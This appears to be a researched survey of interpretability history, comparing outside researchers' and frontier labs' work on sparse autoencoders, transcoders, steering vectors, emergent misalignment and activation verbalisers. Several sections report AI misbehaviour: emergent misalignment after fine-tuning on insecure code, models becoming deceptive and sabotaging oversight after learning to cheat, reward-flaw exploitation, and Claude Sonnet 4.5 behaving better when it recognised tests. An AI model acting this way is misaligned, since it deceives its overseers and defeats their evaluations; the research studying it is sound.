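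Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), supervised by Sharkey, combined the forum work in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The paper lists EleutherAI, MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research as affiliations, but the three lead authors gave Gmail addresses. Huben listed no institution and had a personal grant, which makes Huben an independent researcher in the narrow sense. A cloud company donated the computing time. Anthropic's paper, with 25 authors, followed on October 4.

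| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 6 and 24 layers | A one-layer transformer |
| Where they trained the SAEs | Mainly the residual stream | A layer of 512 neurons |
| Activations used to train an SAE | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Number of features | Usually a small multiple of the 512 or 1,024 dimensions | 512 to 131,072, mainly 4,096 |
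| Encoder and decoder | Share the same directions | Learn separate directions |
| Effect of using the reconstruction | Perplexity rises from 25 to 40 in one layer of Pythia-70M | Keeps 79% of the layer's benefit to prediction, or 94.5% with the largest SAE |

The outside team studied larger language models than Anthropic did. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), a post by a member of the outside team, reports that Anthropic's model had only about 200,000 parameters, against 300 million in the larger Pythia model, not counting the parameters that handle vocabulary. Anthropic put its resources into the SAE, which it trained on at least 160 times as many activations. The outside team could train an SAE in less than an hour on one chip.

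Both teams had to show that their features were interpretable. Cunningham and colleagues used a test that OpenAI researchers had designed for neurons. GPT-4 reads passages in which a feature is active and describes the feature. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, SAE features scored clearly higher than random directions and two standard statistical methods, but the advantage had almost vanished by the last layer. Individual scores were often modest. For example, the first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

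The outside team also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. If a sentence says that Alice and Bob went to a store and Alice gave a snack to someone, the model should predict that the someone is Bob. The team replaced some features with those from a version that named Vanessa instead of Bob, and measured how far the prediction moved towards Vanessa. They needed fewer changes to move it than with principal component analysis, a standard method.

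Anthropic examined individual features in much greater depth. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and forcing it on made the model write Arabic. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity correlated with the first feature's at 0.91.

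One member of the team also rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. On a scale where a score above 8 meant quite interpretable, the median neuron scored 0 and the median sample of a feature's activity scored 12. This is strong evidence that features are more interpretable than neurons in this model, though it depends on one person's judgement and the team's own scale.

The two measures of lost information in the table have different baselines, so they don't show which SAE was more faithful. Both teams left much of their models' computation unexplained.

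Neel Nanda, then commenting as an outside researcher, replicated Anthropic's main result on an open one-layer model and released the code and two trained sparse autoencoders. He also found that the encoder and decoder directions for the same feature differed considerably, which supported Anthropic's decision to learn them separately.

### How independent were the two teams?

The teams seem to have started without knowing about each other. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* suggests that both were pleasantly surprised to discover the overlap, and describes the two papers as a form of replication. But it also says that both teams followed Conjecture's lead, though it leaves open how directly Conjecture inspired Anthropic.

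The acknowledgements show that Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's paper, commented on Conjecture's report before it came out. By June 2023, Bricken was at Anthropic and had replicated some of Conjecture's results. Anthropic credits Bricken in its list of contributions with first building SAEs there and arguing for them, so the method's leading advocate at Anthropic knew Conjecture's work from the start.

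Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that Sharkey's team deserved credit for concentrating on SAEs when Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several approaches. They also described Cunningham's work as a parallel investigation motivated by Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*. Cunningham and colleagues instead named Sharkey's report as their motivation. Both accounts can be true, since Sharkey's report was itself a response to *Toy Models*.

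The teams read each other's drafts before publishing. Adam Jermyn of Anthropic gave feedback on the outside paper, and Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Aidan Ewart commented on Anthropic's.

Anthropic and the outside researchers discovered at about the same time that SAEs find interpretable features in language models, and the outsiders made it public first. Both teams got the idea of using SAEs from Conjecture. Anthropic would probably have arrived at SAEs anyway. It had already named sparse coding as an option, and Bricken had published research on autoencoders that learn sparse features before Conjecture's report appeared. Sharkey himself estimates that the report saved "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months" of work on Anthropic's research agenda. He has little reason to underestimate his own contribution, so a few months is a reasonable upper limit.

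Because Anthropic is so well known, people have sometimes mistaken the order of events. A reviewer on LessWrong thought the earlier work was a reproduction of Anthropic's, and apologised when Sharkey pointed out the dates. The conference version of the outside paper adds to the confusion because it has a different first author and a later year (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). Specialists have mostly got the history right. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites Anthropic's toy models, Conjecture's report and both 2023 papers together as the origin of the method.

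### The labs scale up

Bricken's team predicted that much of the field's progress would now depend on solving a hard engineering problem, of a kind frontier labs were good at. Three labs started working on it in 2024.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together these explained at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to scam emails. When the researchers forced the scam email feature on, Claude wrote a scam email that it would normally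 have refused to write.

Making the SAEs larger also left many features unused, and nearly two-thirds of those in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The team thought it had still missed most of Claude's features, and that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than it took to train Claude.

Cunningham had joined Anthropic by then and co-wrote the paper. A former teammate who stayed outside the company wrote in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that the SAE design was almost identical to what both teams had used eight months earlier. On that reading, Anthropic's new contribution was showing that the method worked at full scale. Outsiders could not have shown this for Claude, and few had the staff to try it on a comparable open model. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that there were about 50 full-time jobs in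 mechanistic interpretability worldwide, 17 of them on its own team.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed the design more. In June 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. They dropped the L1 penalty and instead kept the k most active features for each token, setting the rest to zero. This rule, called TopK, comes from a 2013 paper on autoencoders. In the law example with k = 1, TopK would keep the feature at its full strength of 2, because there is no L1 penalty to shrink it to 1.9.

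Google DeepMind's researchers addressed shrinkage in two other ways. Their Gated SAE, from April 2024, calculates whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. Their JumpReLU SAE, from July, gives each feature a threshold, sets activity below it to zero, and leaves activity above it unchanged.

### Variants from mixed teams

TopK gives every token the same number of features, even though some tokens are harder to explain than others. In 2024, Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, working with Nanda, who was by then at Google DeepMind, proposed a small change called BatchTopK. With k set to 50 and a batch of 100 tokens, it keeps the 5,000 strongest activations across the batch. A simple token might use 20 features and a complicated one 120, as long as the average stays at 50. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda were extending OpenAI's design, and led only on the part they added.

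Matryoshka SAEs address a different weakness, which is that general features tend to break up into narrow ones when researchers enlarge an SAE. In one of Anthropic's larger SAEs from 2023, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of SAEs nested like Russian dolls. The first thousand features might have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first four thousand, and so on. This forces the early features to stay general and lets the later ones specialise.

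Noa Nabeshima and Bussmann's group, both outside the labs' main teams, separately described Matryoshka training on forums in December 2024, and then wrote a joint paper in 2025. Google DeepMind later used the method in its second Gemma Scope collection, so it also meets the test of uptake by a lab. But it is a poor example of outsiders influencing a lab from a distance, because Nanda works at Google DeepMind.

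### From transcoders to circuit tracing

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. An MLP layer, a block of neurons that transforms the activation, sits between two layers of features. Each feature is spread across many of those neurons, so tracing the effect of one feature on another can require following thousands of small, nonlinear steps.

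A transcoder replaces the MLP layer instead of describing its activations. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained a sparse network to predict the layer's output from its input. The formulas are the same as an SAE's, except that the error term compares the result with the MLP layer's output rather than with x.

That makes tracing much simpler. Suppose a feature in an early layer writes the direction (−0.6, 0.8) into the residual stream, and a feature in a later layer reads the direction (0, 1). The dot product of the two directions is 0.8, which is the strength of their connection for every input. If the early feature is active at strength 2, it contributes 1.6 to the later one by the direct path. Researchers can calculate these connections from the weights, then check which ones matter for a particular sentence. Dunefsky and colleagues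 used this to re-examine how GPT-2 small handles sentences about date ranges, where the end year should be later than the start year.

Dunefsky's team, two researchers outside the labs and one inside, gave transcoders their first thorough test, but credited two earlier groups with proposing them without exploring them. One was a team at Anthropic, which published a short note in the January *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection that Anthropic asked readers to treat like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. Dunefsky's acknowledgements also thank Joshua Batson, an Anthropic researcher, for the discussion that inspired the project. Charitable grants and an American government fellowship funded the work, and Yale University supplied the computing time.

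Anthropic's researchers wanted transcoders too, but in May 2024 Templeton and colleagues wrote that they suspected models spread many features over several layers, a problem they called cross-layer superposition. Transcoders that each imitate a single layer would capture only part of such a feature, or would find the same feature again in each layer.

Anthropic's answer, in March 2025, was the cross-layer transcoder. Batson was one of the senior authors of the paper that introduced it, *Circuit Tracing*.

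| Method | What it reads | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation at one point in the model | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input to one MLP layer | The output of that layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer | Part of the output of that MLP layer and every later one |

Anthropic kept the central idea of replacing MLP layers with sparse features, so that the connections between features become simple multiplications. But it let each feature write to all later layers, so a concept that persists through ten layers may need one feature instead of ten. The researchers also had to train the features for all layers together, which takes far more computing power than training one transcoder.

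They then used the features to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another as the model produced a particular answer. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce the answer, Austin. The method is limited because it takes the model's attention patterns as given rather than explaining them, and it has to add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

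Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's work counts as leading for the part they added, because a lab later built a major method on the kind of circuit analysis they had shown to be practical. But Anthropic had suggested the idea before their work and extended it afterward, and Batson was involved in both the suggestion and the extension.

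## Which outside findings changed what the labs did?

The clearest case is emergent misalignment. In February 2025, researchers outside the labs reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. By August, OpenAI had traced the effect to features inside GPT-4o, and Anthropic had used the finding to test ways of controlling a model's character. Outsiders also published a way to make steering vectors with very little compute and did much of the early work on training language models to describe activations, though lab researchers had related ideas of their own in both cases.

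### How two prompts make a steering vector

Two short prompts are enough to make a steering vector, as Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. To steer a model towards love, they ran it on the prompt "Love" and then on "Hate", and recorded the activations at one layer. They subtracted the second set from the first, multiplied the difference by a chosen strength c, and added it to the activations for the user's prompt at the same layer:

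new activation = h + c·(h₊ − h₋)

If each activation had only two numbers, "Love" might produce (3, 1) and "Hate" (−1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (4, 0), which removes what the prompts have in common. Multiplying this difference by c = 0.5 and adding it to an activation of (−1, 2) gives (1, 2), which the later layers then process.

Given the prompt "I hate you because", the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding a vector about weddings at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. The effect on toxic language was smaller. The toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT, an open model from Meta, but the text also became less fluent. In Llama 3, the score fell from 0.114 to 0.108.

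Academic researchers had already steered language models by changing their activations. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to work out how to adjust the activations as the model wrote. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Subramani and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to find a vector that, when added to the activations, made the model as likely as possible to produce a particular sentence. This worked almost perfectly, but they had to repeat the search for every sentence. Turner's team, which cites the paper for the term "steering vector", instead computed a vector by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another.

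Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method in 2023, using probes and dozens of examples to make models more truthful. Panickssery and colleagues then introduced contrastive activation addition (2023 to 2024), which averages the difference over many pairs of prompts so that the wording of any one pair matters less.

The 2024 revision of Turner's paper names two of its seven authors, Alexander Turner and David Udell, as independent researchers. The other five list affiliations with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the University of Bristol, Arb Research, MATS and Anthropic. Some affiliations may be newer than the original work, since the revision includes tests on Llama 3, which did not exist in 2023. Even so, this is a rare case of researchers who were independent in the narrow sense developing a method that the labs later used.

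### Persona vectors

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* presented a way to find a steering vector for almost any character trait. Researchers supply the trait's name, such as "evil", and a description, and an automated system writes prompts that bring out the trait and others that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the average activation over responses that show the trait, minus the average over responses that don't. This is essentially the contrastive recipe with the prompt-writing automated, and Anthropic said the work built on earlier research in the field.

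The new part was how the researchers used the vectors. They trained models on data that tended to make them evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts, and tried two ways to counter the effect. Subtracting the vector after training reversed the change in character but made the models less capable. Adding it during training worked better, preserving good behaviour with little or no loss on a standard test of knowledge. The added vector already pushed the model towards the trait, so there was less pressure for training to change the weights in that direction. The researchers also used the vectors to find training examples likely to produce these traits, including some that a language model judge had missed.

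Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the research and tested the method on two small open-weights models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so outsiders could have run the same experiments. Others soon adopted the method. A later project, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), used the same procedure to extract ten vectors, two for each of the Big Five personality traits. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, which came out of MATS and the company's fellowship, identified a direction associated with helpful, professional characters, again in open-weights models.

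### Making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of tests

Anthropic also used steering to check Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a set of 100 invented scenarios in which the model had a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. It never did, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model would behave just as well if it did not suspect a test.

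The researchers chose 14 vectors that seemed related to recognising tests. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They computed the other four from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", by subtracting the last-token activations for one prompt from those for the other. They then steered the model away from each vector at every token.

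| Test | How often the model remarked on being tested | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering | Misaligned actions by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

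In the invented scenarios, every vector made the model say less often that it was being tested, but most vectors raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1% to 5%, or not at all. Steering with ten random SAE features of the same size produced no misaligned actions, which makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. An earlier snapshot of the model was more sensitive, and some vectors raised its rate of misaligned actions above Claude Sonnet 4's.

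Some of the model's good behaviour therefore depended on its recognising tests. The steered model still behaved about as well as its predecessor or better, which suggests that training had also made real improvements. The evidence is weakened by Anthropic's choosing the steering strengths by trial and error. Anthropic also could not rule out that the vectors contained something about ethics too, or that steering had simply made the model reason less well.

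Outsiders' influence on this experiment is hard to isolate. The four contrastive vectors follow the method that Turner's team published, but Anthropic had been steering models with SAE features since October 2023, when it made a small model write Arabic. The two kinds of vector also seem to have been about equally useful, since one of each increased several kinds of worrying behaviour in longer conversations led by an auditing model. Without any outside work on steering, Anthropic could probably have run a similar test using SAEs alone, though researchers who had no SAE for their model would have been more affected.

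Outsiders were also working on the same problem by then. *Tim Hua's Shortform* described Anthropic's experiment and mentioned a similar project under way at MATS, where researchers had trained models to act differently during evaluations.

The same assessment of Sonnet 4.5 used another outside method, and here the debt is explicit. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath of the start-up Goodfire had published logit diff amplification in 2025. The method exaggerates the differences between two models by changing the scores they give to each possible next token:

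amplified score = new score + α·(new score − old score)

If a word scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, then with the amplification factor α set to 1, it scores 4 in the amplified version. This makes rare new habits more common and easier to notice. Anthropic cited Goodfire's report, amplified the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and found that the amplified model said it was being tested even more often. Because the method needs only the two models' output scores, a start-up could develop it on open models and a lab could apply it to a closed one almost unchanged.

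### Outsiders find emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and seven colleagues published their discovery of emergent misalignment in February 2025. They worked at Truthful AI (a research nonprofit in Berkeley), several universities and other organisations outside the frontier labs. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. When they then asked it about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave malicious answers, although every training example was about code.

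The team adapted the coding examples from a 2024 study led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. The discovery also depended on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let customers train GPT-4o further without seeing its weights. With that access, the team could produce the effect in a leading model but could not record the activations behind it.

OpenAI published its own study four months after Betley's team reported emergent misalignment. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (OpenAI, 2025) credits existing research with showing the effect and says OpenAI set out to learn why it happens. The paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), was written entirely by researchers at OpenAI. It names Betley's team in the first lines of the abstract and reports testing models on 44 of the team's prompts.

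OpenAI first found that the misalignment was not specific to code. GPT-4o also became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about health, law, careers, cars and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Models without safety training were just as vulnerable to this kind of fine-tuning. OpenAI also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. Rewarding wrong answers also produced misalignment, although a score gives the model far less information than a written example.

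To find the cause, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They measured how active each feature was before and after the harmful training. Then they steered the model with the features whose activity had increased most, to see which ones affected its behaviour.

The most influential feature represented what OpenAI called a "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards it caused misalignment without any harmful training, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed the misalignment. The feature was active in every emergently misaligned model OpenAI examined. Sometimes it revealed a problem before the model's answers did, and OpenAI proposed using this kind of check as an early warning. Some reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for bad answers also mentioned a persona, such as a "bad boy persona", in their written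 reasoning.

Fine-tuning on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that had become less active. Turning some of them back up also realigned the models, but turning many of these down in the original model did little to misalign it. The misalignment therefore seems to involve losing helpful features as well as gaining harmful ones.

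Outside researchers raised the problem, and OpenAI analysed it with tools it was already using. The analysis drew on research from both the labs and outside teams. Work by Anthropic's researchers inspired OpenAI's comparison of models before and after fine-tuning. For SAEs, OpenAI cited Cunningham's outside team, Anthropic and its own earlier work. It also cited earlier studies, including a 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, as evidence that a few directions can account for broad changes in behaviour.

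Anthropic also worked on the problem. Its persona vectors team said emergent misalignment had inspired the harmful datasets in its experiments, such as one of wrong answers to math questions. Training on these datasets made models evil and sycophantic, and the team tried to prevent those changes.

### How much the effect matters in practice

The evidence for emergent misalignment is strong in artificial experiments and weaker in realistic ones. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned models were slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

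Mixing in ordinary data also helps prevent emergent misalignment. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained six small open models on data that was half ordinary chat and half bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. Only one of the six showed emergent misalignment.

Researchers were still investigating the causes of emergent misalignment in 2026. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before the harmful training could be used to predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards. Such work requires only models whose activations researchers can record, so outsiders were soon analysing models' internals too. OpenAI's advantage was that it could examine the model in which outsiders had found the effect.

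### From reading words to asking questions

Interpretability researchers have usually had to choose in advance what to look for in an activation. A probe tests for one fixed property, and the logit lens returns only single words. An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes another model's activation as input and describes it in ordinary sentences.

The early methods for getting a language model to explain activations needed no additional training. *Patchscopes* (2024), largely from Google Research, and *SelfIE* (2024), from Columbia University, appeared within about two months of each other. Both insert an activation where the model would normally process a word, then prompt the model to describe what the activation contains. The results can be unreliable because the model wasn't trained on activations from its middle layers in that position.

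In *LatentQA* (2024), the Berkeley researchers Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a model to do this instead. Nobody has a list of activations with their meanings to use as training data, so they controlled what went into the model. They had a commercial model write instructions, such as to act like a pirate, along with questions and answers about the resulting behaviour. They then ran the target model on these instructions, recorded its activations, and trained a second copy of it to answer the questions from the activations. The dataset had 16,732 examples. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, this also trained the second copy on the kind of activations it had to read, which Patchscopes did not do.

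In October 2024, two months before Pan's team posted LatentQA, Costarelli, Allen and Field posted a paper on "meta-models" in which they also trained one model to interpret another's activations, so one could dispute that Pan's team was first. But later researchers mostly built on LatentQA. Transluce, for instance, trained a model to describe what another model believed about its user.

It was unclear how much these systems learned from the activations. If a system can work out the original text from an activation, it can answer questions about the text without revealing anything new about the target model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem, called text inversion, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They taught a target model biographical facts about invented people, gave it a prompt containing only a name, and asked LatentQA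 models about the facts. The answers were not in the prompt, and the LatentQA models did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen and colleagues tried to make the approach work more generally. They trained their Activation Oracles, from December 2025, on about a million examples of three kinds: Pan's questions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a new task of predicting the words before or after the point where an activation came from. This last task can use almost any text because it needs no human or AI labels.

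In one of the hardest tests, the Activation Oracle had to identify a secret word that other researchers had trained models to hint at but never say. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model followed hidden instructions written in code, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. On the invented biographies, accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% without training to 14%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The oracles matched or beat every earlier method that used model internals on all four main tests, and every other method on three of them.

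Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one H100 chip, which a student could afford. But the oracles often gave wrong answers with no indication of uncertainty.

The team combined outsiders and lab staff. Adam Karvonen, who led the project, was a MATS fellow and also listed Truthful AI as an affiliation. Four of the eleven authors were at Anthropic, including Samuel Marks, one of the two supervisors. The others came from Truthful AI, MATS and universities in Switzerland, France and the United States. Anthropic's staff ran the experiments on Claude, which the others could not have done alone.

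They wrote in the paper that it "directly builds on" LatentQA, and in a post about it, *Activation Oracles*, they credited Pan's team with originally proposing the idea. In the post, they also contrasted the idea with Anthropic's main approach of trying to understand a model's computations step by step. This is good evidence that outsiders led some of Anthropic's researchers in a new direction.

Criticism came from a mixed group too. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports on a MATS project, supervised by Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind, in which researchers tried the published oracles on safety problems and found them of little use. A version for a machine-learning conference, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, describes answers too vague to be proved wrong and details confidently made up when the researchers pressed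 for them. Text inversion explained many of the apparent successes. By June 2026, *Building Better Activation Oracles* had identified faults in both Pan's dataset and the word-prediction task, and proposed using better conversations and activations from several layers at once.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

Anthropic removed the need for correct answers altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two models. A verbaliser turns an activation into a written description, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the higher the verbaliser's reward. For an activation h, a description z and a reconstruction R(z), training minimises the average squared error:

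loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The team reports success as the fraction of variance explained. If the average error is 0.08, and guessing the average activation every time would give an error of 0.40, the score is 1 − 0.08/0.40, or 0.8. The formula doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

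During the release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used the method to find out why an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker, long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. This is persuasive evidence for the method because the researchers could check the explanation against the data.

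The team also looked for signs that Claude recognised tests without mentioning it. The descriptions suggested this in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. There is no direct way to check what the model believed, so the team tested whether steering it changed the measure as expected. They used contrasting prompts to compute vectors for being tested. The measure rose when they steered the model towards these vectors and fell when they steered it away.

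In another experiment, AI agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with the new tool could identify the cause without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. But when agents had access to just the initial training data, a simple search of it worked well and the new tool added nothing.

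The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about a Korean dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

### Where the idea of reconstruction came from

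Anthropic's researchers acknowledged LatentQA and Activation Oracles as earlier ways of describing activations in words, and they used Pan's dataset in one of their experiments. Several of them had also worked on Activation Oracles. But the method of reconstructing activations from text had other sources. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, proposed something similar in 2023, a year before LatentQA. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented Anthropic's version while an Anthropic Fellow.

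A third version appeared at nearly the same time. In the forum post *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev described training a verbaliser and a reconstructor together on Qwen3-8B, starting from the Activation Oracles design. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues said Chalnev had reached the idea independently and they learned of it while writing their paper. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also treats the two as independent proposals.

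Chalnev was much less optimistic about the results. The reconstructor could use a description to pick the right activation out of a set of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, yet the descriptions were often wrong. One described a text about Alice giving away apples as being about Sarah giving away marbles. A simple probe identified the sentiment of a text 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a language model reading the descriptions. For arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, the descriptions never contained the right answer, although a probe could read its first digit from the activation every time.

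This supports the main objection to Anthropic's method. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation but be wrong about what the activation does, as in the example of Sarah's marbles. Anthropic warns in its paper that nothing in training guarantees accurate descriptions, but its researchers treated better reconstruction as a sign of more informative descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead judges each claim separately and compares the usual reconstructor with one trained independently of the verbaliser. More training may not solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that every test score improved early in training, but some auditing scores later fell.

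The cost has also made the method harder for small groups to use. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on sixteen H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, compared with ten chip-hours for the Activation Oracle on Qwen3-8B. The comparison is rough because Gemma is a larger model, but an amateur could afford only the Activation Oracle. Anthropic released its code and several trained autoencoders for open models, which let outsiders study the method without paying for the training.

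### How strong is the evidence that outsiders led?

Emergent misalignment comes closest to meeting all three tests of leading. Outsiders published it first, two frontier labs built new research on it, and both labs said so. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have found the effect eventually, since they routinely train models on imperfect data. But neither had published anything on it before Betley's team did, and the timing and direction of their 2025 studies are hard to explain without that discovery. Outsiders led by finding the problem, and OpenAI then produced the most detailed early explanation of it.

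LatentQA is the best example of an outside method changing a lab's research. Pan's team at Berkeley published it, researchers at Anthropic helped extend it a year later, and their colleagues then used a descendant of it to audit Claude. The case that outsiders led is weaker here than for emergent misalignment, because Google researchers had already published Patchscopes and people close to Anthropic had been discussing reconstruction since 2023. Pan's team showed that a language model could learn to answer questions about activations, but did not originate the training signal that Anthropic eventually used.

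Outsiders clearly published on steering first, and Anthropic clearly used the technique, but it is much less certain that the outside work changed what Anthropic did. The company already had SAE features to steer with, and the idea of adding directions to activations had been in the academic literature for years. Turner's team made steering easy enough for almost anyone to try, which probably mattered more to other outsiders than to a lab with its own SAEs.

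## What did outsiders do with Anthropic's Jacobian lens?

Within days of Anthropic publishing the Jacobian lens in July 2026, outsiders were running versions of it on dozens of open models. Their tests had mixed results, and in August a small group fixed the lens's weakest part. In October a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme used that fix in a new version. The Jacobian lens was a refinement of a method that a volunteer had posted online six years earlier.

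### Two lenses from outside the labs

A language model picks its next word by multiplying its final activation by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to activations from earlier layers of GPT-2. The result was the logit lens:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here h is the activation, norm rescales it, W_U is the unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked words are what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. This works because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an early activation has as many numbers as the final one and often uses similar directions. It fails when an early layer stores a word in a different direction from the final layer.

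The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but was often brittle on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trained a correction for each layer, made up of a matrix A and a constant b, while leaving the model itself unchanged:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(A·h + b))

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" (2023) tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters and found it more reliable and less biased than the logit lens. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and universities. It included Logan Smith, who later that year worked on the sparse autoencoder paper from outside the labs, and Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote LatentQA.

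### How the Jacobian lens works

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, and a lens that does this well can hide the steps that led to that prediction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead fitted the Jacobian lens to estimate how the final layer would respond to a small change in an earlier activation.

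Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the unembedding reads the first as "valley" and the second as "Mars". An earlier layer represents Mars with its first number instead, so the logit lens reads its activation of (2, 0) as "valley". A researcher increases that first number by 0.1 and measures the change in the final layer. The final layer's second number rises by 0.12 on one prompt and 0.08 on another, while its first number doesn't change. The average rise is 0.1, or 1 per unit of increase in the earlier layer. Applying that ratio to (2, 0) gives (0, 2), which the unembedding reads as "Mars".

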